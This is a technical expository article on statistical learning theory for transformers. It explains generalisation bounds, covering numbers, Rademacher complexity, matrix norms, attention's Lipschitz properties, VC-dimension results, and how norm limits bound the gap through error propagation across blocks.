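# Norm-bounded parameter classes in the statistical learning theory of transformers, and what operator norms explain about generalisation

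## What is a generalisation bound, and how is the size of a weight matrix measured?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Theorists have proved such bounds for many kinds of model, and more recently for the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Most of the transformer bounds require that the weight matrices, the tables of numbers that training adjusts, not be too large. The size of a matrix is often measured by its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, but a matrix with a small operator norm can still be very large by other measures.

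### The gap between training data and new data

Suppose a source $\mathcal D$ produces pairs $(X,Y)$ of an input and its correct answer, and a learner receives $n$ independent pairs from it. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction between 0 and 1. In the simplest case a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer 0, so that the average loss is the error rate. For a function $f$ from inputs to predictions there are then two averages to consider:

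$$\hat R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(X_i),Y_i),\qquad R(f)=\mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal D}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

We can compute the training loss, $\hat R_n(f)$, from the data. The expected loss, $R(f)$, is the average loss over everything the data source might produce, and we cannot compute it directly. The generalisation gap is the absolute difference between the two, $|R(f)-\hat R_n(f)|$.

These bounds assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then used on Twitter. Both are in English, but a bound on the gap for the first does not apply to the second.

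Take first a single function that somebody fixed before seeing any data. Its $n$ losses are independent random numbers with average $R(f)$, and the training loss is their mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on means of bounded random numbers, then gives, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$|R(f)-\hat R_n(f)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

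With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.014, so the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one for at least 95 per cent of the samples the source could supply. The probability refers to the sample, not to $f$. A sample can mislead by chance, just as a fair coin can land heads a thousand times running, and $\delta$ is the probability of a misleading sample that we agree to tolerate.

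### Why choosing from the data breaks the argument

Training searches a set of candidates for an $f$ with a low training loss, so the choice of $f$ depends on the same sample used to measure its loss. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be picked.

Seldin also gives an example where the measurement fails badly. There are $2n$ students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The candidates include every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers, so for any training sample of $n$ students, some candidate fits them all and has a training loss of 0. But at least half of the students are not in the sample, and because ID numbers carry no information about birthdays, the chosen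 rule does no better than chance on them. Its expected loss is therefore at least one quarter, however large $n$ is. The single-function bound, wrongly applied here, would put the gap close to zero.

Uniform convergence repairs the argument by bounding the gap for every candidate at once. Let $\mathcal F$ be a finite class with $|\mathcal F|$ members. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each member separately, but with the smaller failure probability $\delta/|\mathcal F|$. Even if no two failures ever coincide, the chance that at least one occurs is at most $|\mathcal F|\cdot\delta/|\mathcal F|=\delta$ (probabilists call this step the union bound). Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

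$$|R(f)-\hat R_n(f)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F.$$

Since the inequality holds for every member of the class, it holds for whichever one training returns, regardless of the training method. The class need not contain a correct function, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The gap is of order $\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal F|/n}$, so the bound grows slowly with the size of the class. With the same 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, choosing among a million functions instead of fixing one in advance raises the bound from 0.014 to 0.030.

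The bound can be too large to be useful. The class of birthday rules has $2^{2n}$ members, so $\ln|\mathcal F|=2n\ln2$, and the bound is at least $\sqrt{\ln 2}\approx0.83$ for every $n$. This is consistent with the true figure but doesn't help, because a coin toss has an error rate of 0.5. Theorists call a bound vacuous when it is no better than what one knows without any data. The clearest example is a theorem that limits an error rate to 100 per cent or more.

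A neural network with $P$ weights, each stored in 32 bits, can compute at most $2^{32P}$ different functions. The finite-class bound is then roughly $\sqrt{11P/n}$, which is below 1 only when there are more than eleven independent examples per weight. A network with 100 million weights would need over a billion examples. Zhao reaches a similar conclusion for infinite classes by counting the patterns of labels they can produce on a sample. That bound becomes useful only once the number of examples is at least of the order of the number of weights, and many practical networks have far more weights than examples.

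One way to estimate a finished model's error rate is to test it on fresh examples. Because the model is fixed before the fresh data arrive, the single-function bound applies, and 10,000 test examples determine the error rate to within 1.4 percentage points. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, considers this a quite precise way to predict performance, but notes that labelled examples are expensive and that one would rather use them for training. The test also doesn't explain why the model does well on data it wasn't trained on. A bound that depends only on the training data and the trained weights could, in principle, show which property is responsible. Nagarajan also warns against judging such a bound by its numerical value alone, because losing a modest constant factor in a proof can make it vacuous. It may be fairer to judge the bound as an explanation by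 whether it rises and falls with the real gap as the amount of data or the label noise changes.

### One transformer block in formulas

The functions studied here are transformers. The input is a sequence of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width of the network. These vectors form the rows of a $T\times d$ matrix $X$. Each block of the network first uses attention to mix information between tokens, then transforms each token's vector separately.

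Attention uses three weight matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ produce a score for every pair of tokens, and the value matrix $W_V$ produces the content that the tokens pass on:

$$Z=XW_Q(XW_K)^\top=XW_{QK}X^\top,\qquad W_{QK}=W_QW_K^\top.$$

The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the weights then average the values:

$$A_{st}=\frac{\exp(Z_{st})}{\sum_{j=1}^T\exp(Z_{sj})},\qquad \mathrm{head}(X)=A\,XW_V.$$

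If a sequence has two tokens and token $s$ has scores of 0 and 1.1 with them, the weights are about 0.25 and 0.75, and row $s$ of the output is the average of the two value vectors with those weights. The queries and keys affect the output only through the product $W_{QK}$, so many theorems bound that product.

A feed-forward step follows, with a weight matrix $W_M$ and a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$, for instance the one that replaces negative numbers by zero. Normalisation, written $\Pi$, comes before and after it. In the theory $\Pi$ leaves a row alone if its Euclidean length is at most 1 and otherwise shrinks it to length 1:

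$$\mathrm{block}(X)=\Pi\big(\phi(\Pi(\mathrm{head}(X)))\,W_M\big).$$

A transformer of depth $L$ applies $L$ such blocks in turn, each with its own matrices. It then produces a single number by taking the inner product of the final vector at one designated position with a readout vector $w$.

This model comes from Sakai and Imaizumi's *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026), which follows *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021) by Edelman, Goel and colleagues. It simplifies working transformers, which run several attention heads in parallel, add each step's input back to its output (a residual connection), and use normalisation layers that rescale short vectors as well as long ones. Edelman and colleagues extend their analysis to parallel heads, but the resulting bound grows as a power of the number of heads.

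A theorem about this model holds for a parameter class, which is a set of weight settings. A typical class contains every setting in which $W_{QK}$, $W_V$ and $W_M$ have operator norm at most $B$ in each block and $w$ has length at most some fixed number. Each setting defines one function, and these functions make up the class $\mathcal F$.

### Measuring an infinite class

The theory treats weights as real numbers, so $\mathcal F$ is infinite and $\ln|\mathcal F|$ cannot measure its richness. Two other quantities are used instead.

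The covering number is the number of functions one needs in order to approximate the whole class to a chosen accuracy. Fix an accuracy $\varepsilon>0$ and inputs $X_1,\dots,X_n$. Then $\mathcal N(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest set $\mathcal C\subset\mathcal F$ such that every $f\in\mathcal F$ has some $\tilde f\in\mathcal C$ with

$$\max_{i\le n}|f(X_i)-\tilde f(X_i)|\le\varepsilon.$$

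The metric entropy is the logarithm of the covering number. Both depend only on the functions' values on the $n$ inputs, so two functions that agree on those inputs are treated as the same. When the outputs are matrices, as inside a transformer, Sakai and Imaizumi measure the distance between two outputs by the length of the longest row of their difference.

For example, let $f(x)=ax$, where the single weight $a$ and the input $x$ both lie between $-1$ and 1. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the ten functions with $a=-0.9,-0.7,\dots,0.9$ are enough, because every permitted $a$ is within 0.1 of one of these values. At that accuracy, the infinite class can be treated as a class of ten functions. If $a$ were unbounded, no finite set would be enough.

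Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match pure noise. Attach to each training input a random sign $\sigma_i$, plus or minus 1 with equal probability, and look for the function whose outputs line up best with the signs:

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(X_i)\right].$$

The expectation runs over the signs and the sample, and the supremum (sup) is the largest value the class can reach or approach. For a single fixed function, the quantity is zero because the signs cancel on average. A rich class contains a function that matches almost any signs well.

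Zhao applies the measure to a classifier's errors instead of its outputs, taking absolute values, and bounds the gap for the whole class by twice the complexity plus a term like Hoeffding's. If a class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample, its complexity is at least one half, because some classifier in it errs on exactly the examples whose sign is plus. The bound is then at least 1, which makes it vacuous. Large networks come close to this in practice. Zhao cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which deep networks learned randomly assigned labels on real inputs almost perfectly. A useful bound therefore requires a smaller class than all the functions the architecture can compute, and limiting the weight matrices is one way to get such a class.

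### Measuring a weight matrix

Every matrix $W$ has singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge0$, the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. (They have nothing to do with the random signs above.) Several of the usual measures depend on the singular values alone:

- The operator norm, or spectral norm, is the largest of them, $\|W\|_2=\sigma_1$.
- The Frobenius norm is $\|W\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{ij}W_{ij}^2}$, which also equals $\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$.
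- The rank is the number of singular values above zero.
- The Schatten quantity with index $p$ is $\sum_i\sigma_i^p$. At $p=2$ it is the squared Frobenius norm, and by convention it is the rank at $p=0$.

Mixed norms are computed directly from a matrix's entries. The (2,1)-norm is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the columns, $\|W\|_{2,1}=\sum_j\big(\sum_i W_{ij}^2\big)^{1/2}$, and the (1,1)-norm is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries.

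Two 768 by 768 matrices show how much these measures can differ; 768 is the width of the smallest GPT-2 language model. The first is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The second has 1/768 in every entry, so it replaces each coordinate of a vector with the average of all the coordinates. Neither matrix lengthens any vector, and each preserves the length of some nonzero vectors, so both have operator norm 1.

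| Measure | Identity | Every entry 1/768 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator norm | 1 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 27.7 | 1 |
| (2,1)-norm | 768 | 27.7 |
| (1,1)-norm | 768 | 768 |
| Schatten quantity, $p=1$ | 768 | 1 |
| Rank | 768 | 1 |

The operator norm depends only on the direction a matrix stretches most. If a 768 × 768 matrix has operator norm 1, its other 767 singular values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A matrix that passes on all 768 numbers in a vector can therefore have the same operator norm as one that passes on only their average. The operator norm does limit growth through a chain of layers, because the operator norm of a product is at most the product of the operator norms.

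The Frobenius norm accounts for every direction, but it doesn't distinguish how many directions a matrix stretches from how strongly it stretches them. A matrix that stretches one direction by 27.7 and erases the rest has the same Frobenius norm as the $768 \times 768$ identity. The rank counts directions but ignores strength. Adding 767 singular values of 0.001 to the averaging matrix raises its rank from 1 to 768, although its action hardly changes. The Schatten quantity with $p=1$ rises only from 1 to about 1.77, and Sakai and Imaizumi accordingly treat the Schatten quantities with $p$ between 0 and 2 as a kind of soft rank.

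Mixed norms depend on the coordinates used to write the matrix, which can be an advantage or a drawback. A matrix with $1/\sqrt{768}$ all along its first row and zeros elsewhere has a (2,1)-norm of 27.7, but its transpose has a (2,1)-norm of 1. The (1,1)-norm is the same for both matrices in the table, but it is about 21,300 for a Hadamard matrix (an array of plus and minus ones with perpendicular columns) whose columns are scaled to length 1. This scaled matrix has the same singular values as the identity. Mixed norms thus tend to be smaller for weights that are sparse in the given coordinates, a property that singular values do not reflect.

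For a matrix of width $d$ and rank $r$ the measures obey

$$\|W\|_{2,1}\le\sqrt d\,\|W\|_F\le\sqrt{dr}\,\|W\|_2,\qquad \|W\|_{1,1}\le d\,\|W\|_F\le d\sqrt r\,\|W\|_2.$$

Sakai and Imaizumi note that the matrix with equal entries attains these limits, and that trained matrices may fall well below them. Both matrices in the table meet the first chain with equality. A theorem that assumes only an operator norm of at most 1 must therefore cover both, so the best bound it can use on the (2,1)-norm is 768. A limit of 1 on the Frobenius norm would admit the averaging matrix but exclude the identity.

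## Why do the theorems assume that the weights are bounded?

The theorems assume bounded weights partly for technical reasons. If weights can grow without limit, covering numbers and Rademacher complexities become infinite, and a tiny change in one weight can move the output by any amount. Theorists also wanted bounds that don't depend on the number of weights, because many networks have more weights than training examples. Some theorems about transformers do hold for arbitrary real weights, but they are informative only with enormous amounts of data.

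### Unbounded weights have no finite cover

Take a transformer $f$ whose output on the first training input is 1. The output is an inner product with the readout vector $w$, so multiplying $w$ by $c$ multiplies the output by $c$. If $w$ may have any length, the class contains $cf$ for every real $c$, and its outputs on that input fill the real line. Each function in a cover accounts for only an interval of length $2\varepsilon$, so the covering number is infinite.

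The Rademacher complexity is also infinite, because whenever the random signs give a nonzero average, scaling $w$ makes that average as large as we like. Requiring $\|w\|\le B$ removes the problem, since about $B/\varepsilon$ functions then cover all the rescaled copies of $f$ to within $\varepsilon$.

Clipping the outputs to the range from $-1$ to 1 makes the covering number finite, but the resulting bound on it is too large to be useful. The clipped outputs on $n$ inputs form a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. We can cut the cube into $\lceil 2/\varepsilon\rceil^n$ cells of side at most $\varepsilon$ and keep one function per occupied cell. This bounds the metric entropy, the logarithm of the covering number, only by $n\log\lceil 2/\varepsilon\rceil$, so a generalisation bound of order $\sqrt{\text{metric entropy}/n}$ doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. To get a bound that shrinks, we need to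 restrict the functions further.

### Small changes must have small effects

Many proofs build a cover by rounding the weights to nearby values and then bounding how much the output changes. In a two-layer network with one weight per layer, $f(x)=bax$, changing $a$ by $\eta$ changes the output by $|b|\,|x|\,\eta$. If $b$ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed rounding precision for $a$ keeps this change small for every $b$. These proofs must therefore bound each layer's weights to control the effect of rounding errors in the other layers.

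The lemma that Edelman and colleagues use to pass from covering numbers to the generalisation gap requires bounded outputs and a loss that is both bounded and Lipschitz, which means that an output error of $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. Language models normally train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. This loss is unbounded because that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. But if the scores of all $K$ possible tokens lie between $-A$ and $A$, the loss is at most $2A+\ln K$.

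Attention causes a further difficulty that no limit on the weights can cure. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Their argument works with tokens that are single numbers. Suppose there are two tokens, $x_1=0$ and $x_2=s$, and every weight equals 1. Both of the first token's scores are zero, so it attends equally to the two tokens and its output is $s/2$. Now move $x_1$ from 0 to a small number $\eta$. The score for the second token becomes $\eta s$, the attention on that token rises by about $\eta s/4$, and the output rises by about

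$$\eta\left(\frac{s^2}{4}+\frac12\right).$$

The error grows by a factor of 25.5 when $s=10$ and by about 2,500 when $s=100$. With more tokens, the variance of the token values replaces $s^2/4$. This variance can be arbitrarily large, so the factor can be too, even though every weight matrix has operator norm 1.

Errors in the attention weights behave similarly. Changing $W_{QK}$ by a matrix of operator norm $\eta$ can change the score for a pair of tokens by as much as $\eta$ times the product of the two token vectors' lengths. The theorems therefore limit the inputs as well. Edelman and colleagues assume a fixed maximum length for every token vector, while Sakai and Imaizumi's model relies on the normalisation $\Pi$ to limit the lengths.

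Kim and colleagues note that bounded inputs make attention Lipschitz, with a constant that depends on the input range. The explicit constants in the literature also grow with sequence length, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review. As an alternative to bounding the inputs, Kim and colleagues propose scoring each pair of tokens by the squared distance between query and key. This version of attention is Lipschitz over all inputs, provided that queries and keys share the same weights. But it is a different architecture, so it doesn't remove the assumption from theorems about standard transformers.

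### Networks with more weights than examples

Classical theory limited the gap by the size of the network, and by that standard modern networks should generalise badly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how little such a theory can explain. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten categories. They then trained the same networks on the same pictures with random labels, without changing the training settings. These are their results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or altered copies of the pictures:

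| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Inception classified every training picture correctly with both sets of labels, but its generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with real labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the pictures and the number of examples has the same value in both cases. To be valid, it must therefore be at least 0.90 for the real labels too, however sharp the proof. Bounds based on the VC dimension or the Rademacher complexity of the whole class are of this kind, because neither measure depends on the labels.

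*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same inference from the other direction. If these networks could compute only simple functions, their training error on random labels would have been high, but it was not.

Zhang and colleagues also showed by construction that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. Networks can therefore have capacity of the order of their number of weights, so capacity estimates of that size are not just a result of loose proofs.

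Something besides the architecture must distinguish the two cases, and the size of the weights was a long-standing candidate. In the 1990s, Peter Bartlett bounded the capacity of networks of sigmoid units, which have smooth, bounded output, in terms of the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit, regardless of the number of units. Zhang and colleagues point out that this result does not cover networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and have unbounded output.

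Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, had already asked which norms can control capacity when the network may be infinitely wide. They took the $\ell_p$ norm of the weights entering each unit, which is the $p$-th root of the sum of the $p$-th powers of their absolute values, and combined these norms across units with an $\ell_q$ norm. Their bound does not depend on the width when $1/p+1/q\ge1$, which includes the Frobenius norm ($p=q=2$).

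When $1/p+1/q<1$, a norm limit does not control the capacity of very wide networks. This includes a separate limit on the Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weight vector. If we replace a unit by $H$ identical copies and the next unit averages them, with weight $1/H$ on each, the function stays the same but the averaging unit's weight vector has length only $1/\sqrt H$. Repeating this across layers makes the product of the lengths as small as we like, even for complicated functions. Neyshabur and colleagues also found that an exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable when the only limit is on the overall norm of the weights.

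### The template: operator norms, a second norm and the margin

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved the bound on which much of the later work is modelled. It applies to feed-forward classifiers, not transformers. Let the weight matrices be $W_1,\dots,W_L$, with the nonlinear functions between them having Lipschitz constant at most 1 and sending zero to zero. The network gives each category a score, and the margin of an example is the score of the correct category minus the highest other score. Let $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ be the fraction of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every $\gamma>0$ satisfy

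$$R(f)\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_F\,C(f)}{\gamma\,n}\ln h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

$$C(f)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^L\left(\frac{\|W_i\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

Here $R(f)$ is the error rate, $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared input lengths, $h$ is the largest dimension of any matrix, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. For inputs of length 1 we have $\|X\|_F=\sqrt n$, so the main term is of order $C(f)/(\gamma\sqrt n)$.

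The two factors of $C(f)$ come from different steps of the proof. The product of operator norms limits how much an error can grow through the layers. The second factor measures how many functions are needed to cover each layer's matrices. The operator norm alone does not determine this second factor. For a single layer, the $768\times768$ identity gives $C(f)=768$ and the matrix with $1/768$ in every entry gives 27.7, although both have operator norm 1.

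Dividing by the margin makes the bound comparable across networks of different scales. Multiplying the last weight matrix by 10 changes no prediction, but it multiplies every margin by 10. If the bound depended on $\gamma$ but not on the norms, one could make it arbitrarily small by scaling up the weights, and Nagarajan uses this to show that such a bound would be invalid. In the formula above, $C(f)$ also grows tenfold, so the ratio $C(f)/\gamma$ stays the same.

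Bartlett and colleagues tested these quantities on AlexNet with CIFAR-10. The product of operator norms was larger for random labels than for real ones, as was the generalisation gap. The product kept growing during training after the gap had levelled off, but dividing by the margins removed that growth. The raw margins looked similar for real and random labels, whereas the normalised margins were clearly smaller for random ones. The bound therefore ranks these cases correctly, but this doesn't show that its numerical value is informative, and later experiments on other networks found norm measures that fail even at ranking.

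### From a limit fixed in advance to the trained weights

The bound above holds for every network, but its proof starts from a class with fixed norm limits. We can't set the limits to match a trained network's norms, because they would then depend on the sample. Peeling solves this by applying the union bound to a sequence of limits.

Suppose that for each limit $B$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all networks of norm at most $B$ have a gap of at most

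$$G(B)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Apply this theorem for $B=1,2,3,\dots$, allowing the $k$-th application a failure probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$. These probabilities add up to exactly $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ all the statements hold together. After training, round the measured norm up to the next whole number $k$. The gap is then at most

$$G(k)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln(k(k+1))}{2n}}.$$

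With 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and $k=1000$, the second term rises from 0.012 to 0.029. That is a low price for leaving the norm open.

A deep network has many norms that might not be fixed in advance. Bartlett and colleagues peel over the margin, the size of the data, and both the operator norm and the (2,1)-norm of every layer. The term this adds to the bound depends on each norm only through its logarithm, but the logarithms add up over the layers. For 12 matrices with operator norm 10 and (2,1)-norm 1,000, and with 50,000 examples, peeling adds about 0.18 to the bound on the error rate.

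A peeling argument, which takes a union bound over classes with increasing norm limits, extends the theorems to every trained network, since trained networks have finite norms. The guarantee is weaker for networks with larger weights.

### A good model must exist within the limit

Many theorems compare the trained model with the best model in the class. Let $\hat f$ have the lowest training loss in the class, let $f^*$ have the lowest expected loss, and suppose that no member has a gap larger than $g$. Then

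$$R(\hat f)\le\hat R_n(\hat f)+g\le\hat R_n(f^*)+g\le R(f^*)+2g.$$

A tight norm limit makes $g$ small, but it may also exclude every good model and so make $R(f^*)$ large. In a language model with 50,000 possible tokens and one readout vector per token, if the final vector and the readout vectors all have length at most 1, every score lies between $-1$ and 1. No token can then get a probability above 0.015 per cent, however predictable the text. To give one token a probability of 90 per cent, the scores must be able to range from about $-6.5$ to 6.5.

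For this reason, some papers pair the limit with an explicit construction of a good model. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) study transformers that receive a small data set as their input sequence and must predict a new case from it. They construct transformers of moderate depth and norms that carry out standard statistical methods such as ridge regression. One construction uses $L+1$ layers to approximate $L$ steps of gradient descent. They then show that training on polynomially many sequences is enough to learn such models.

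Their norm adds the operator norms of the value and feed-forward matrices, takes the largest over the query and key matrices, and then takes the largest total over the layers. They say they made these choices for convenience, since their results depend on the norm only through its logarithm. Doubling every weight matrix in their construction would therefore barely change the guarantee.

### Bounds that need no norm limit

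The scaling problem doesn't arise for error rates. The networks $f$ and $cf$ classify every input identically when $c$ is positive, so rescaling doesn't make the class richer. The relevant measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, the bound on the gap shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, however large the weights are.

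Even a single unbounded weight can make the VC dimension infinite. The rule "answer yes if $\sin(ax)>0$" has only the weight $a$, yet for any $n$ there are $n$ inputs that it can label in every way, because a sine wave crosses zero infinitely often. Sigmoid networks, which are built from exponentials, have finite VC dimension even with arbitrary real weights, as Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre proved in 1997. Each input divides the space of weight settings into a part where the network answers yes and a part where it answers no. To label $n$ inputs in all $2^n$ ways, the boundaries between these parts must divide the space into at least $2^n$ pieces. Karpinski and Macintyre used Askold Khovanskii's earlier limit on the number of pieces for equations built from polynomials and exponentials.

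Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, extended the method to transformers with softmax attention and any number of layers. They introduce extra variables to remove divisions and square roots, leaving only polynomials and simple exponentials. Softmax contributes one exponential for every pair of tokens, so the number of exponentials grows as $T^2$. Khovanskii's limit has the square of that number in the exponent, so the VC dimension is of order at most $T^4$ for a fixed architecture. The gap is therefore at most of order $T^2/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms.

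*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that a fixed architecture also has finite pseudo-dimension, the counterpart of the VC dimension for real-valued outputs.

Dooley and colleagues point out that norm bounds get worse as the input vectors get longer, so the new bound is tighter when those lengths grow fast enough with $T$. But the $T^4$ has a large constant in front of it. The proof multiplies the number of exponentials by up to the number of weights $P$, so with $L$ layers and $H$ heads the leading term is about $(PLHT^2)^2$.

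Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, get a far smaller figure for hard attention, in which each token attends only to the positions with the highest score. For arbitrary real weights, they prove an upper bound of order $LP\log(TP)$ and a nearly matching lower bound.

Real computers store weights in finite precision, and the count of $2^{32P}$ functions for 32-bit weights limits the VC dimension to $32P$. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, 12 layers, 12 heads and sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. For a network of that size, leaving out unknown constants, the three limits are as follows:

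| Class of networks | Limit on the VC dimension | Value at this size |
|---|---|---|
| Any network with 32-bit weights | $32P$ | about $4\times10^9$ |
| Hard attention, real weights | order $LP\log(TP)$ | about $10^{11}$ |
| Softmax attention, real weights | order $(PLHT^2)^2$ | above $10^{32}$ |

The hard-attention figure is higher than the 32-bit one because a real number can hold unlimited information. In their lower-bound construction, Yang and colleagues use the digits of a single number to store a list of positions to look up. With 12 lookups and 1,024 tokens, that number needs more than 120 binary digits.

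All three limits require billions of independent sequences or more, and all three are the same for real labels as for random ones. Because the hard-attention result is nearly tight, no theorem that covers every real-valued weight setting and every data source can require far fewer sequences for that class. A theorem that requires fewer sequences than there are weights has to use something about the trained network or the data. Weight norms are one option, and Zhao also lists margins, compression and priors.

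## How does a limit on weight norms become a limit on the generalisation gap?

Edelman and colleagues used norm limits to bound the generalisation gap by building a finite set of transformers that approximates every transformer in the parameter class. The size of that set replaces $|\mathcal F|$ in the bound for finite classes. As in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, operator norms limit how far errors spread, and (2,1)-norms limit how many matrices it takes to build the set.

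The model is the simplified transformer described earlier. In each block, let $B_{QK}$, $B_V$ and $B_M$ be the limits on the operator norms of $W_{QK}$, $W_V$ and $W_M$, and let $S_{QK}$, $S_V$ and $S_M$ be the limits on their (2,1)-norms. The readout vector $w$ has length at most $B_w$. The activation function $\phi$ maps zero to zero and has Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, which is 1 for the ReLU. Every token vector that enters a block has length at most 1.

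### An error in one matrix

We start with the query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ because it acts through the softmax. Suppose we replace it with an approximation $\tilde W_{QK}$ and keep everything else fixed, with $\|x_s(W_{QK}-\tilde W_{QK})\|\le\varepsilon_{QK}$ for each of the given token vectors $x_s$. The score of token $s$ for token $t$ is $x_sW_{QK}x_t^\top$, and $x_t$ has length at most 1, so no score changes by more than $\varepsilon_{QK}$.

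Edelman and colleagues then use a lemma about the softmax. For any two rows of scores $u$ and $v$,

$$\sum_t\big|\mathrm{softmax}(u)_t-\mathrm{softmax}(v)_t\big|\le 2\max_t|u_t-v_t|.$$

Suppose the scores change at rates $\delta_t$, and let $p_t$ be the current attention weights. Differentiating the softmax shows that the weight on token $t$ changes at the rate $p_t(\delta_t-\bar\delta)$, where $\bar\delta=\sum_sp_s\delta_s$ is the weighted average of the rates. Both $|\delta_t|$ and $|\bar\delta|$ are at most $\max_t|\delta_t|$, and the $p_t$ sum to 1, so the absolute rates of change of the weights sum to at most $2\max_t|\delta_t|$. Integrating this bound along the straight line from $v$ to $u$ gives the lemma.

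In the earlier example, scores of 0 and 1.1 gave weights of about 0.25 and 0.75. Raising the second score to 1.6 gives about 0.17 and 0.83. The weights change by a total of 0.16, and the lemma allows up to 1. The number of tokens does not appear in the lemma, so the limit is the same for ten tokens as for a million.

The head's output for token $s$ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors $x_tW_V$, each of length at most $B_V$. If the attention weights change by at most $2\varepsilon_{QK}$ in total, the output changes by at most $2B_V\varepsilon_{QK}$.

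The value matrix is easier to handle. If $\tilde W_V$ is off by at most $\varepsilon_V$ on every token, the output error is an average of these errors, so it is also at most $\varepsilon_V$, again regardless of sequence length.

The normalisation $\Pi$ never increases the distance between two vectors, the activation increases it by a factor of at most $\lambda$, and the feed-forward matrix by at most $B_M$. The approximation of $W_M$ adds its own error $\varepsilon_M$. Altogether, if we approximate all three matrices in a block and keep its input the same, each row of the output moves by at most

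$$\nu=\varepsilon_M+\lambda B_M\,\varepsilon_V+2\lambda B_MB_V\,\varepsilon_{QK}.$$

Only operator norms appear in this formula.

### How the error grows from block to block

In a deep network, the blocks after the first also receive slightly wrong inputs. Suppose every token vector that enters a block is off by at most $\eta$, while the block's own matrices are exact. Each score $x_sW_{QK}x_t^\top$ depends on two token vectors, so it moves by at most $2B_{QK}\eta$. By the softmax lemma the attention weights change by at most $4B_{QK}\eta$ in total, which moves the head's output by at most $4B_{QK}B_V\eta$. The value vectors have themselves moved by up to $B_V\eta$. After the feed-forward step, the error is at most $c\,\eta$, where

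$$c=\lambda\,B_M\,B_V\,(1+4B_{QK}).$$

This is the propagation factor, the proof's upper bound on how much one block can multiply an incoming error. The 1 in the bracket comes from the values and the $4B_{QK}$ from the attention weights.

Write $c_\ell$ and $\nu_\ell$ for the factor and the new error in block $\ell$. The error $e_\ell$ after block $\ell$ satisfies $e_\ell\le c_\ell e_{\ell-1}+\nu_\ell$, with $e_0=0$. Unrolling this from the first block to the last gives

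$$e_L\le\sum_{\ell=1}^L\alpha_\ell\,\nu_\ell,\qquad \alpha_\ell=\prod_{j>\ell}c_j.$$

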